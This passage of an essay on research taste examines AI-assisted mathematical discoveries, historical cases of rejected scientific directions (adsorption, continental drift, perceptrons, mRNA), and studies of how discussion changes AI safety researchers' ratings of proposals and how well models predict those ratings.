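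Gowers suggests a way to measure how much the experts were missing. He imagines giving an expert the shortest series of hints that would let them reconstruct a proof. If the hints take $k$ binary digits to write and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly $2^k + t$, because an expert without hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" is a single yes-or-no hint, but it carried more than one digit of information for people who thought the conjecture was true. For someone who gave a counterexample a 5% chance, it would carry $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ digits. Sawin thought another useful hint would be to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the full series would be fairly short, though he calls this wild speculation.

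So the right approach was easy to put into words, but nobody could have given a good reason beforehand to expect it to succeed. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the mathematicians who studied the proof could have found a counterexample if someone had gathered them to look for one, but she sees no particular reason why anyone would have done so. Wood, like Gowers when he made his estimate, already knew the answer. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

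It's also unclear whether the model had better taste. In its written reasoning, it suggested that the very large degree of some examples might be "a source of possible counterexamples", which justifies looking there but hardly suggests that the search would succeed. Arul Shankar, who read that reasoning, reports that the model went quickly through a vast number of ideas, mostly looking for counterexamples, and became methodical once it reached the right one. He thinks this may reflect good intuition, a willingness to try long shots, or a tendency to attempt constructions. A system that can quickly try a hundred approaches has less need to predict which will work.

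OpenAI had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and Wood points out that a published success leaves out all the times AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) lists ten notable conjectures that people claimed to have disproved with AI that year, and notes that one of the disproofs is allegedly invalid. Such a list can't show how often mathematicians' beliefs are wrong, because it leaves out the conjectures that turned out to be true.

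### Believing the Riemann hypothesis without a way to prove it

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, implies that the primes are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. Mathematicians believed it strongly enough to prove large parts of number theory on the assumption that it holds. Yet many experts spent little time trying to prove it because they saw no clear path to a solution, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

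On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct.

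Alpöge could explain where his approach came from. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* recounts that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's proof relied on a tool from calculus that breaks down when applied to whole numbers. By Alpöge's account, he replaced this tool with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many of them the proof needed. This is Pólya's argument from resemblance applied to a method. Anyone can understand the argument, but Stepanov's proof was 57 years old, so the resemblance alone does not explain why the approach deserved more effort in 2026 than in 1990.

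The proof doesn't supply that explanation either. Alpöge warned that his account of Claude's part of the argument "might make zero sense". Michael Rubinstein's guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still took 13 hypotheses for granted. Mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true some time before they could follow why, and following the proof is a different matter from understanding why anyone should have expected this route to succeed.

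### A counterexample with no visible origin

Even a short, simple result can hide the judgment that led to it. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps built from polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5.

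*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Tao's calculation of how surprising the example is. A general map of degree seven in three dimensions has 360 coefficients to choose. Its determinant can have 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant term must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations. Because there are far more equations than unknowns, Tao thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to have found the example.

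The count is a poor heuristic argument that no counterexample exists. It treats the equations as independent, yet some very simple maps satisfy them all, such as the one that replaces $x$ with $x+y^7$ and leaves $y$ and $z$ unchanged. An outsider could check that objection in a minute. The objection weakens the reason for believing the conjecture but doesn't suggest where to look for a counterexample.

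In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) writes that he had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the counterexample. He set out to show how someone could have reached one using only elementary mathematics and no AI. Tao also reconstructed the example from simpler pieces, but he still lacked a fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. Both mathematicians had to see the example before they could explain how someone might find it.

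## Research directions that lost the argument and proved right

Scientists have rejected some research directions, often with good arguments, and accepted them decades later. These cases seem to support the idea that research taste can't be fully expressed in arguments, because someone kept working on the right thing but couldn't persuade anyone else. One such person was Michael Polanyi, who lost an argument about gases to Albert Einstein long before he wrote about tacit knowledge.

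### Polanyi's theory of adsorption

In 1914 Polanyi proposed that a solid surface attracts gas molecules with a force that depends only on how far away they are, whatever other molecules lie in between. Gas near the surface would then condense into a layer several molecules thick. From 1916 the American chemist Irving Langmuir developed a simpler theory, in which the layer is only one molecule thick. In his formula, the fraction of the surface covered at pressure $P$ is

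$$\theta = \frac{\alpha P}{1 + \alpha P},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that experimenters measure. However high the pressure, the fraction never exceeds 1. Polanyi had no such formula and could not say what kind of force was at work.

When Polanyi presented his theory in Berlin in 1921, Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber both rejected it, according to Palló's *Polányi kontra Einstein*. Polanyi was 30, had recently emigrated from Hungary and had little formal training in chemistry. Einstein and Haber thought that only electrical forces could attract molecules to one another, that these forces were too weak to hold several layers, and that the first layer would screen the rest from the surface. Palló considers this a reasonable objection. Polanyi spent years on further experiments, but the results were not clear enough to change anyone's mind.

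In 1930 the physicist Fritz London used quantum mechanics to calculate a weak attraction between molecules, one that other molecules do not screen. Polanyi saw that this attraction could hold thick layers together, and believed he had won. But Langmuir used his 1932 Nobel lecture to argue against multiple layers. Chemists eventually kept both theories, Langmuir's for gases that bond chemically to a surface and Polanyi's for gases held there by weaker physical forces.

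Writing in *Science* in 1963, Polanyi described how his theory had been rejected and defended the people who rejected it. He argued that scientists need a shared view of how nature works and have to presume that evidence against it is mistaken, even though this will sometimes suppress a true idea. He also admitted that he would never have developed the theory if he had known more physics, because his ignorance protected him from powerful but false objections.

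This is weak evidence of taste, since Polanyi had not considered the main objection and judged it mistaken. He may also have overstated his certainty. He wrote that the criticism did not shake his belief in the theory, but his former student Eugene Wigner remembered that Polanyi was astonished when Wigner showed him results that strongly supported thick layers.

Somebody could also have answered Einstein and Haber in 1921. The chemist Mihály Beck, whom Palló cites, points out that they ignored van der Waals forces, the weak attractions that allow gases to condense into liquids. Argon condenses when cold enough, so its atoms must attract one another, and a second layer on a surface might need little more than this attraction. A judge could have followed this reply but would still have had to weigh it against Einstein's opinion.

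### Continental drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued in the early twentieth century that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. He pointed out that their coastlines fit together and that distant continents have similar fossils and rock formations. He also cited traces of an ice age that peaked about 280 million years ago. These traces lie scattered over almost half the Earth, including its hottest deserts, but on Wegener's map of the ancient continents they cluster around the South Pole. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, this climate evidence impressed even his critics.

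The strongest objection to continental drift was that no known force could move a continent. Wegener suggested the Earth's rotation and the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon, but *Wegener Continental Drift* notes that both are orders of magnitude too weak. The objection was sound against those forces but much weaker against drift itself, because fossils and glacial deposits can show that continents moved even if the cause is unknown.

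Geologists also soon had a better candidate for the cause of drift. Oreskes recounts in *Continental Drift* that Arthur Holmes proposed slow currents in the Earth's mantle, driven by heat from radioactivity, that carry the continents along. Critics objected that earthquake waves show the mantle to be solid, and Holmes answered that a material can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under steady pressure. Scandinavia's slow rise since its ice sheet melted supported his answer. Geologists now accept currents in the mantle as the cause of drift.

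Oreskes rejects the usual explanation that continental drift failed for lack of a mechanism. Opposition was fiercest in the United States, and she traces it to commitments American geologists already held. They believed a good scientist weighs several hypotheses at once, and Wegener seemed to be collecting evidence for one. Drift also conflicted with a model of the Earth's crust that had predicted gravity measurements across the country very precisely. In 1933 two geologists explained the fossils shared between continents by narrow land bridges that had since sunk. The only evidence for most of these bridges was the fossils, but the idea was popular. Historians still disagree about how good the critics' case was. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes the common view that the papers at a 1926 symposium in New York were strong enough to justify rejecting drift.

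The advocates kept going largely because drift solved problems that its rivals did not. In 1921 the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". Oreskes (2011) uses his remark in *Plate tectonics* to show that the field was ready for a new theory. Alexander du Toit in South Africa went on collecting geological evidence and published a long synthesis in 1937.

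New kinds of data changed most geologists' minds. In the 1950s, British physicists studying the magnetism of old rocks found that the continents had probably moved. Three researchers then predicted that if new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, the sea floor should carry parallel stripes of rock magnetised in opposite directions. By 1966, surveys that the US Navy had supported for military reasons had confirmed the prediction. But the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys still opposed continental drift when he died in 1989 (The Mountain Mystery, *100 Years of Drift*, 2016).

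### Neural networks after Minsky and Papert

In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, announced the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns from examples rather than from programmed rules. A grid of input points fed a middle layer of units, each connected to some of the points. An output unit computed a weighted sum of the middle layer's signals and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Training adjusted only the weights in this sum. Rosenblatt argued that such machines resembled the brain, and he supported his case for them with a theorem that if any setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, training will find such a setting in a finite number of steps.

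Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT replied in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that for many simple tasks no such setting exists. The smallest example has two inputs, and the output unit should fire when exactly one of them is on. Call the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the threshold $t$. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so $t \geq 0$. It must fire for either input alone, so $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$. But then

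$$w_1 + w_2 > 2t \geq t,$$

and the unit also fires when both inputs are on. The general version of this task is to tell whether the number of active points is odd or even. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can do this only if at least one unit in the middle layer is connected to every point on the grid, which defeats the purpose of combining small pieces of local information.

The proof was correct, but it applied only to machines with one trained layer. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, shows that researchers had known since at least 1961 that extra units between input and output could solve some of these problems. In the two-input case, an added unit that fires only when both inputs are on can cancel their combined signal. But nobody had a reliable way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert, who won the argument, also relied on taste in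 judging whether anyone would find one. They offered only what they called an intuitive judgement that adding layers would lead nowhere, and it turned out to be wrong.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block answered that people cannot tell odd from even at a glance either, so the perceptron's failure to do so hardly counted against it as a model of human perception. That was a fair reply for a psychologist, but it would not have reassured someone paying for a useful machine. Minsky told Olazaran that perceptron researchers had wanted money for bigger machines but "didn't seem to be going anywhere". Given the results at the time, it was reasonable to stop building bigger perceptrons but premature to give up on networks with more layers.

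Few of the original advocates kept working on neural networks. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute switched to robots that followed symbolic rules, and another group moved into signal processing. Rosenblatt continued in growing isolation and died in a boating accident in 1971. Others revived the field in the 1980s with backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error and adjusts them all. Most AI researchers still used other methods until 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest. *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy* attributes the delay partly to missing ingredients such as graphics processors and large collections of labelled images, which no argument in 1969 could have supplied.

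### Karikó's work on messenger RNA

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, believed that doctors could give patients synthetic mRNA so that their own cells would make a protein the patients needed. The same method could produce a harmless piece of a virus to train the immune system against it.

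Funders repeatedly turned down Katalin Karikó. Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel* reports that the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995 because her superiors thought her mRNA work unproductive. They were judging her output, which is easier to measure than the promise of a research direction but is limited evidence of it.

The scientific objection was serious. Messenger RNA (mRNA) breaks down easily, and when researchers injected synthetic mRNA into animals, it caused inflammation and made them ill. For years Karikó had no answer to this. Biologists did not identify the first receptor that detects RNA until 2001, and it responded to double-stranded RNA, whereas mRNA has a single strand.

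In 1997 Karikó met Drew Weissman, an immunologist, at a photocopier, and they began to work together (Rey, 2023). Weissman later recalled that other groups had seen the mice fall ill and concluded that nobody could use mRNA in a living animal. He and Karikó asked why the mRNA made the mice ill. RNA from mammals provoked a much weaker reaction than RNA made in the laboratory, and it contained more chemically modified building blocks. When they put modified blocks into synthetic RNA, most of the inflammation disappeared. They published this in 2005, after Nature rejected the paper without sending it to reviewers.

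From then on their case was legible, because an outsider could understand the problem, the proposed cause and the experiment that removed that cause. Before then, Karikó could have said little more than that an obstacle with an unknown cause might have a solution, which is a reason to investigate almost any obstacle. She has said that after her demotion she focused on what she could do next. That explains how she kept going, but it doesn't explain why continuing was the right decision.

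The paper did not bring quick acceptance. Karikó left for the German company BioNTech in 2013, and most people first heard of the technique when it produced vaccines against COVID-19 in 2020. The first two authorised mRNA vaccines both contained a modified building block of the kind she and Weissman had studied. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that a lack of money held mRNA vaccines back more than a lack of understanding, since an emergency programme resolved many problems of design and manufacture within months. But researchers had been improving the technique since 2005, so the speed of 2020 does not show that money alone would have been enough in 1995.

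### Why the advocates turned out to be right

These four stories are often told as if they were the same, but the advocates were in very different positions.

| Direction | Strongest objection | Was it sound at the time? | What changed minds | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick layers of adsorbed gas | Electrical forces are too weak, and the first layer screens the rest | Reasonable, though it ignored van der Waals forces | A force calculated from quantum mechanics | Too little evidence, and a bet that paid |
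| Continental drift | No force could move continents | Against Wegener's forces, but not against drift | Magnetism in rocks and on the sea floor | Good reasons, badly weighed |
| Neural networks | A perceptron cannot do some simple tasks | For one trained layer, but not for several | Backpropagation, then faster hardware and more data | Wrong stated reasons for a right direction |
| Messenger RNA | It is unstable and makes animals ill | Yes, until 2005 | Modified RNA, then successful vaccines | Too little evidence, and a bet that paid |

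Wegener and Holmes published their reasons for continental drift, and a careful reader could have followed them, so the case does not suggest that they had judgment that argument could not convey. Experts in the United States understood the reasons but gave them too little weight. A judge from another field, with no attachment to American ideas about method or to a particular model of the crust, might even have done better.

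Karikó's stated reasons explain less of her persistence before 2005. She may have noticed something about how cells handled RNA that made the obstacle look temporary, which would be the kind of taste the senior researcher claims for project B. Or she may have been one of many determined scientists working on unsolved problems, and hers happened to have a solution. The outcome is the same in either case, so we cannot use it to determine which is true.

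Rosenblatt's theorem was true, but it did not cover the networks that eventually worked, so it gave no reason to expect them to succeed. Perhaps he sensed that machines that learn from examples had a future and gave the best argument he could find. That would fit the evidence that people often misreport the causes of their judgments. But "neural networks" is also such a broad direction that someone who backed it would be right if any method in the family succeeded within sixty years. A bet on the perceptron itself would have lost.

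### Directions that deserved to lose

Anyone who wants to learn from these cases also has to count the advocates who were just as sure but wrong. In the 1960s the Soviet chemist Boris Derjaguin reported that water condensed in very thin quartz tubes turned into a thick liquid that boiled and froze at unusual temperatures. Other laboratories reproduced the effect, and chemists began to call the substance polywater. Critics suspected contamination. Chemical analysis found impurities in the samples, and in 1973 Derjaguin accepted that these explained the effect. He was a capable scientist, and physical chemists still use the DLVO theory of colloids, an important theory partly named after him.

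In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. They said the cell gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Physicists objected that fusion on that scale would also have released enough radiation to kill the people in the room, and most laboratories that tried to repeat the result failed. Fleischmann, a highly respected scientist, defended the work for the rest of his life.

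Critics of Polanyi and critics of cold fusion made much the same argument, that known physics ruled the effect out. Both sets of advocates could answer that known physics might be incomplete, which was correct in Polanyi's case. A judge who heard only the form of the arguments could not have told the two cases apart and would have had to look at the measurements. Chemists agreed that gases stick to surfaces but disagreed about why, whereas other laboratories could not even establish that cold fusion cells produced extra heat.

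Failures like these are much easier to forget than Wegener, so the remembered cases make rejected directions seem more likely to prove right than they are. Suppose scientists reject 1,000 research directions over a century, and 20 later prove right. Those 20 could fill a book, even though the experts were right 98% of the time. If the senior researcher defends project B by pointing out that geologists laughed at Wegener, the head of the laboratory learns nothing about B, because the researchers behind the 980 directions that failed could have said the same.

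Nobody knows what percentage of the research directions that lost the argument were right. A historian's count would probably be too low, because directions that everybody drops leave no results. This also makes persistence look more valuable than it is, since nearly every famous vindication involves an advocate who carried on and produced the evidence.

### How to tell taste from stubbornness

Persistence would be informative if it were more common among advocates of the right directions than among advocates of the wrong ones. Say that advocates persisted for at least ten years with 16 of the 20 right directions, and with 196 of the 980 wrong ones. Among rejected directions with persistent advocates, the share that proved right would be

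$$\frac{16}{16 + 196} \approx 7.5\%.$$

This is almost four times the original 2%, but more than nine in ten of these directions would still fail. Whether they are worth funding depends on the payoff. If a direction costs 10 units and failure is worth nothing, success must be worth more than 500 units to justify the cost at a 2% chance, and more than about 133 at 7.5%. A funder might reasonably accept those odds for a new kind of vaccine but not for a slightly better laser. If advocates had persisted with 784 of the wrong directions, the same 80% as for the right ones, their persistence would have carried no information about which directions were right.

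Nobody has these figures, and collecting them properly would take an experiment. Reviewers would score many research directions on their written cases alone. Researchers who knew the data first-hand would then rate how promising they found each direction, before any results came in. A funder would support a random selection of the directions. If those the researchers favoured succeeded more often than others with the same written score, the researchers knew something that the written cases had left out.

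If 2% of the less favoured directions succeed and 4% of the favoured ones do, such an experiment would need about 900 directions in each group to detect the difference, at the error rates used earlier for a single researcher's record. With small projects, where perhaps 20% of the less favoured group and 35% of the favoured group succeed, about 110 in each group would be enough. Archives of rejected grant applications are a cheaper substitute because they include the failures, but outcomes are known only for work that somebody carried out anyway.

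### How long to wait

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when scientists are right to stay with a struggling idea. In 1970 he proposed judging whole research programmes, which are series of theories that share core assumptions. Researchers protect the core by changing other assumptions when something goes wrong. A programme is progressive while these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true. It is degenerating when the changes only explain away known problems. The magnetic stripes on the sea floor are a good example of progress, because continental drift and sea-floor spreading led researchers to expect a pattern that geologists had no other reason to look for.

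Lakatos also held that there is no "instant rationality". A degenerating programme can recover, so nobody can prove at the time that its supporters are wrong to continue. Palló suggests that, in Lakatos's terms, Polanyi's approach still had progressive elements in 1921, when its critics thought it was out of date. Neural networks, which looked like a degenerating programme in 1970, looked progressive by 1990.

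The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos, objected that this gives scientists no advice. If they may wait for a programme to recover, they may always wait longer, so the standard never forbids anything. The remaining supporters of cold fusion can say that they have waited less than forty years, and that continental drift took longer to be accepted. Lakatos answered that he was offering a way to assess programmes, and that scientists could stay with a degenerating one if they were honest about its record. But he also thought that journals and funders could refuse to support it. Feyerabend's objection applies fully to that suggestion, because funders would need to know how much failure justifies refusing support.

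The head can set her own limit. She might fund project B for six months and stop if the researcher's advance predictions about the anomaly fail. She would base the length of the trial on her budget, not on a theory of rationality, and could defend it that way. The known risk is that she would stop a project that would have succeeded. Even a five-year limit would have ended all four successful directions before their main objections were answered, though it would also have ended cold fusion in 1994.

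## What changes when researchers argue over proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much discussion changed researchers' judgments in AI safety. Ten researchers scored research proposals alone, discussed them with a partner, and then scored them again.

### How the experiment worked

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's four-month fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. The final set had 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and each was less than a page long.

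The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Each set of three proposals went to four of them, who gave every proposal an overall score from 1, for a typical idea from a language model, to 5, for something an experienced full-time researcher might suggest. They also rated their confidence in each set of scores as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs and discussed their differences before each revised their own scores, but partners did not have to agree. They had about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it.

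Two people who have just talked may agree only because one gave in. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not heard the conversation but had held their own by the second round of scoring. Higher agreement between the pairs would mean that two separate conversations had moved people towards the same view.

### Agreement before and after discussion

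Each comparison is a choice of the better of two proposals, so choosing at random would give 50% agreement. The table shows how often researchers agreed with the other pair of researchers on proposals from the same set, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
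| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

These counts leave out ties. Baig and colleagues also give slightly higher ones, such as 76 and 65 for strong confidence.

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It rose only among judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about, and the 58 comparisons behind the 68% leave a lot of room for chance. If they were independent of one another, the 95% interval would be

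$$0.68 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{58}} \approx 0.68 \pm 0.12,$$

or roughly 56% to 80%. By the same method, the nine-point rise from 59% has a margin of about 17 points either way, so there may have been no rise at all. The comparisons are not independent either, because one researcher supplied 30 of the 58 and three researchers supplied none.

Some of the rise may come from researchers learning when not to be confident. The percentages imply that the number of strongly confident judgments that matched the other pair hardly changed, going from about 41 to about 39, while the number that did not match fell from about 29 to about 19. This is consistent with discussion mostly leading people to withdraw their confidence, or call a tie, where they had disagreed with others. These are net totals, so different judgments may have moved in and out of the group. Still, a laboratory head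 would benefit from discussion even if it only showed experts which opinions to hold less firmly.

Baig and colleagues checked whether averaging could explain the result, since the average of two noisy scores is usually more reliable than one score. For judgments that researchers were strongly confident about before discussion, they averaged each score with the partner's earlier score. Agreement with the other pair was 57% (44 comparisons), no better than before. This suggests that discussion did more than cancel out noise. But selecting judgments by confidence may still have affected the result, because the averages used confidence ratings from before the discussion. A better check would take the judgments that ended with strong confidence and measure how often the same researchers' original scores agreed with the other pair. If they already agreed 68% of the time, the discussion changed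 only the confidence ratings.

The best evidence that discussion helped comes from clear preferences. When a strongly confident researcher scored two proposals at least two points apart, the other pair agreed 46% of the time before discussion (26 comparisons) and 83% after it (18 comparisons). Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, but the best result among many small groups is often a lucky one. Baig and colleagues also excluded ratings for another 24 questions from the study. Four of the researchers had scored these under a slightly different process, and their agreement was much lower.

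### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions. The model Claude Fable 5 summarised the disagreements in the transcripts, drew up a list of causes, and assigned a main cause to each of 129 disagreements.

| Main cause | Share | What argument can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about how well a technique will generalise | 23% | Locate the difference, which evidence would have to settle |
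| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Locate the difference |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Remove it by pointing to the passage |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% | Remove it by naming the work |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Remove it if they can agree on what the text means |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% | Remove it by agreeing on a rule |
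| Other | 19% | Unknown |

Argument could in principle remove the causes of 37% of the disagreements. Another 44% came from expectations and weights, where argument can show two people exactly what they disagree about but may not bring them to agree. Knowing the source of the disagreement still helps the head decide what to do. She can pay for a small test if two researchers differ over whether a technique will generalise, or decide how much tractability matters to her laboratory if they differ over weights, as the two reviewers who scored projects A and B did.

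The percentages depend on how a language model read the transcripts and on the reasons the researchers gave, which may not have been the real causes of their judgments.

The percentages also don't show how many disagreements ended. If discussion had removed every removable disagreement, and each removal had led to agreement, overall agreement would have risen from 53% to roughly $0.53 + 0.47 \times 0.37 \approx 70\%$. Instead, it fell to 49%. Either many misreadings survived the discussions, or researchers cleared them up but still disagreed for other reasons.

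One pair explained their reasons clearly and kept their rankings. The first researcher preferred the simplest proposal because it was a basic step that later work would need. The second thought it merely restated the question, and preferred a less obvious proposal, citing earlier research that made it look promising. After talking, the first researcher gave the two proposals equal scores but still listed the simple one ahead, and the second did not change their view. A head listening to them would have understood both positions and learned that the choice depended on how much she valued novelty over groundwork, but not which researcher was right.

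### How well models predict the researchers' choices

Baig and colleagues tested AI models on the clearest judgments, using 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence after discussion. The models had to say which proposal the researcher preferred. Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, with 60%, and the weakest scored 41%. The other pair of researchers would have matched an estimated 77% of these choices. On the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, the figure was 83%.

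The gap between 60% and 77% is less certain than it looks. Each model's score has a margin of about 10 points either way. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and on the 52 pairs without them, researchers scored about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%. One researcher's preferences supplied the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs. The researchers had also discussed the proposals with a partner, while each model worked alone. The 77% figure comes from cases chosen for being clear. On an ordinary pair of proposals, before any discussion, one researcher predicted another's preference little better than chance.

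The models were normally given the rubric that the researchers had used, which included instructions to mark down ideas already carried out in a well-known paper and to ignore details that would be easy to fix, such as the choice of dataset. The rubric raised Fable 5's score from 46% to 60%, but raised the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3 only from 58% to 59%. When models were also given examples of the researchers' scores and comments, Kimi K3 reached 66%, Fable 5 was nearly unchanged at 59%, and Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. In their explanations, models with examples often relied on crude patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

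A written rule also did little to prevent one common mistake. The rubric rules out judging proposals by how closely they answer the question, because all of them answer it well enough. Models still judged them that way when both proposals came from the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points, though the test covered only 18 pairs.

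Another result suggests a criterion that the rubric could have stated more plainly. Baig and colleagues asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their own ratings of importance, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.83. The researchers' preferences barely followed those ratings (0.07 to 0.23). They correlated more with the models' ratings of novelty (0.36 to 0.51) and tended to favor the less tractable proposal. So the models could identify novelty, which the researchers valued, but gave it almost no weight. The rule "prefer the newer idea, even if it looks harder" is easy to state, and a judge with no experience could apply it, but it may not be good advice.

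### Rating arguments when nobody knows the answer

People may agree more easily about an argument than about a proposal. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests for questions that no experiment or proof can settle in practice, such as many in philosophy and AI risk. The largest test, LMCA, contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts. Experts rated each argument on criteria including how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, and whether its claims are correct, and then gave it an overall rating.

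*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but people on both sides often agree on which arguments matter. One text in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This fails because the premise only reports what someone believes. Three experts gave the objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while the model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critic objects that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this objection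 0.95, 1 and 1. They could agree on both ratings without agreeing about whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is".

To estimate how far experts agree, four to six people independently rated each of about 50 arguments, then discussed them for seven to eight hours in total. They talked over wide differences, and anyone who had missed a point could add a revised rating while the original stayed on record. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that an ideal judge would score about 85 on LMCA. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, the score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. If the ratings followed bell curves, a judge with a correlation of 0.85 would put two random arguments in the same order as the experts about 82% of the time.

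That is far above the 53% for research proposals, but the comparison makes arguments look easier to agree on than they are. The LMCA raters belonged to one small circle, which also wrote the rubric and some of the arguments. Many of the arguments are plainly weak, which makes them easy to rank. Cooper and colleagues also warn that style can reveal an argument's quality, because the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. Even so, there is good reason to expect more agreement on arguments, because raters can read both the position and the objection, whereas judging a research proposal requires forecasting what will happen.

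Skill at one task also doesn't guarantee skill at the other. Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index in August 2026 (73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91) but got only 51% of the research proposals right.

### Discussion where the answers are known

Nobody has carried out the 135 proposals, so higher agreement about them may not mean better judgment. Researchers can tell the two apart only by using questions with known answers.

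Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone, then groups of five took a minute to agree on an answer to each of four questions, and finally everyone answered alone again. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. Averages for questions that nobody had discussed improved by less than 3%, so thinking again was not enough to explain the gain. In a smaller repeat of the experiment, participants said they had reached agreement mainly by sharing arguments and reasoning together.

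Discussion brought people within each group closer together but moved the groups further apart. Suppose the true answer is 100 and three groups start with averages of 125, 130 and 135. They agree closely, but all are wrong. If discussion moves them to 85, 100 and 115, they agree less, but their overall average is right. Someone who didn't know the answer and measured only agreement between groups, as Baig and colleagues did between pairs, would conclude that discussion did harm. So neither the fall in overall agreement from 53% to 49% nor the rise to 68% proves that the researchers' judgment got worse or better.

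Discussion can also spread mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges read debates between AI systems about little-known scientific developments. Groups of human judges were most accurate when they took a weighted vote without discussion, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. When similar judges deliberated, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than mistaken minorities corrected theirs, even when the correct minorities had been more confident. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. Comparing separate pairs, as Baig and colleagues did, protects against one persuasive partner, but not against a mistaken argument that occurs to both pairs. All ten of their researchers came through two organisations and may share mistaken assumptions, as the web-page experts seemed to.

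Doing the research would be a direct check. Each proposal was meant for two people working for four months, so running all 50 in the benchmark would take about 400 person-months. For a smaller test, a laboratory could run only the pairs of proposals on which a researcher's preference reversed during discussion, and see whether the revised choice did better than the original. Telling a 65% success rate from luck would again take about 67 results.

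## Models that predict taste without stating reasons

The AI models used to predict the AI safety researchers' preferences had only a rubric and, at most, some examples. A model can instead learn from thousands of past decisions without being given reasons for them. If it predicts new decisions well, the judgments follow a pattern, even if the people who made them cannot describe it. The laboratory head would still have to decide how much weight to give a prediction that comes without an explanation.

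### Formulas fitted to experts

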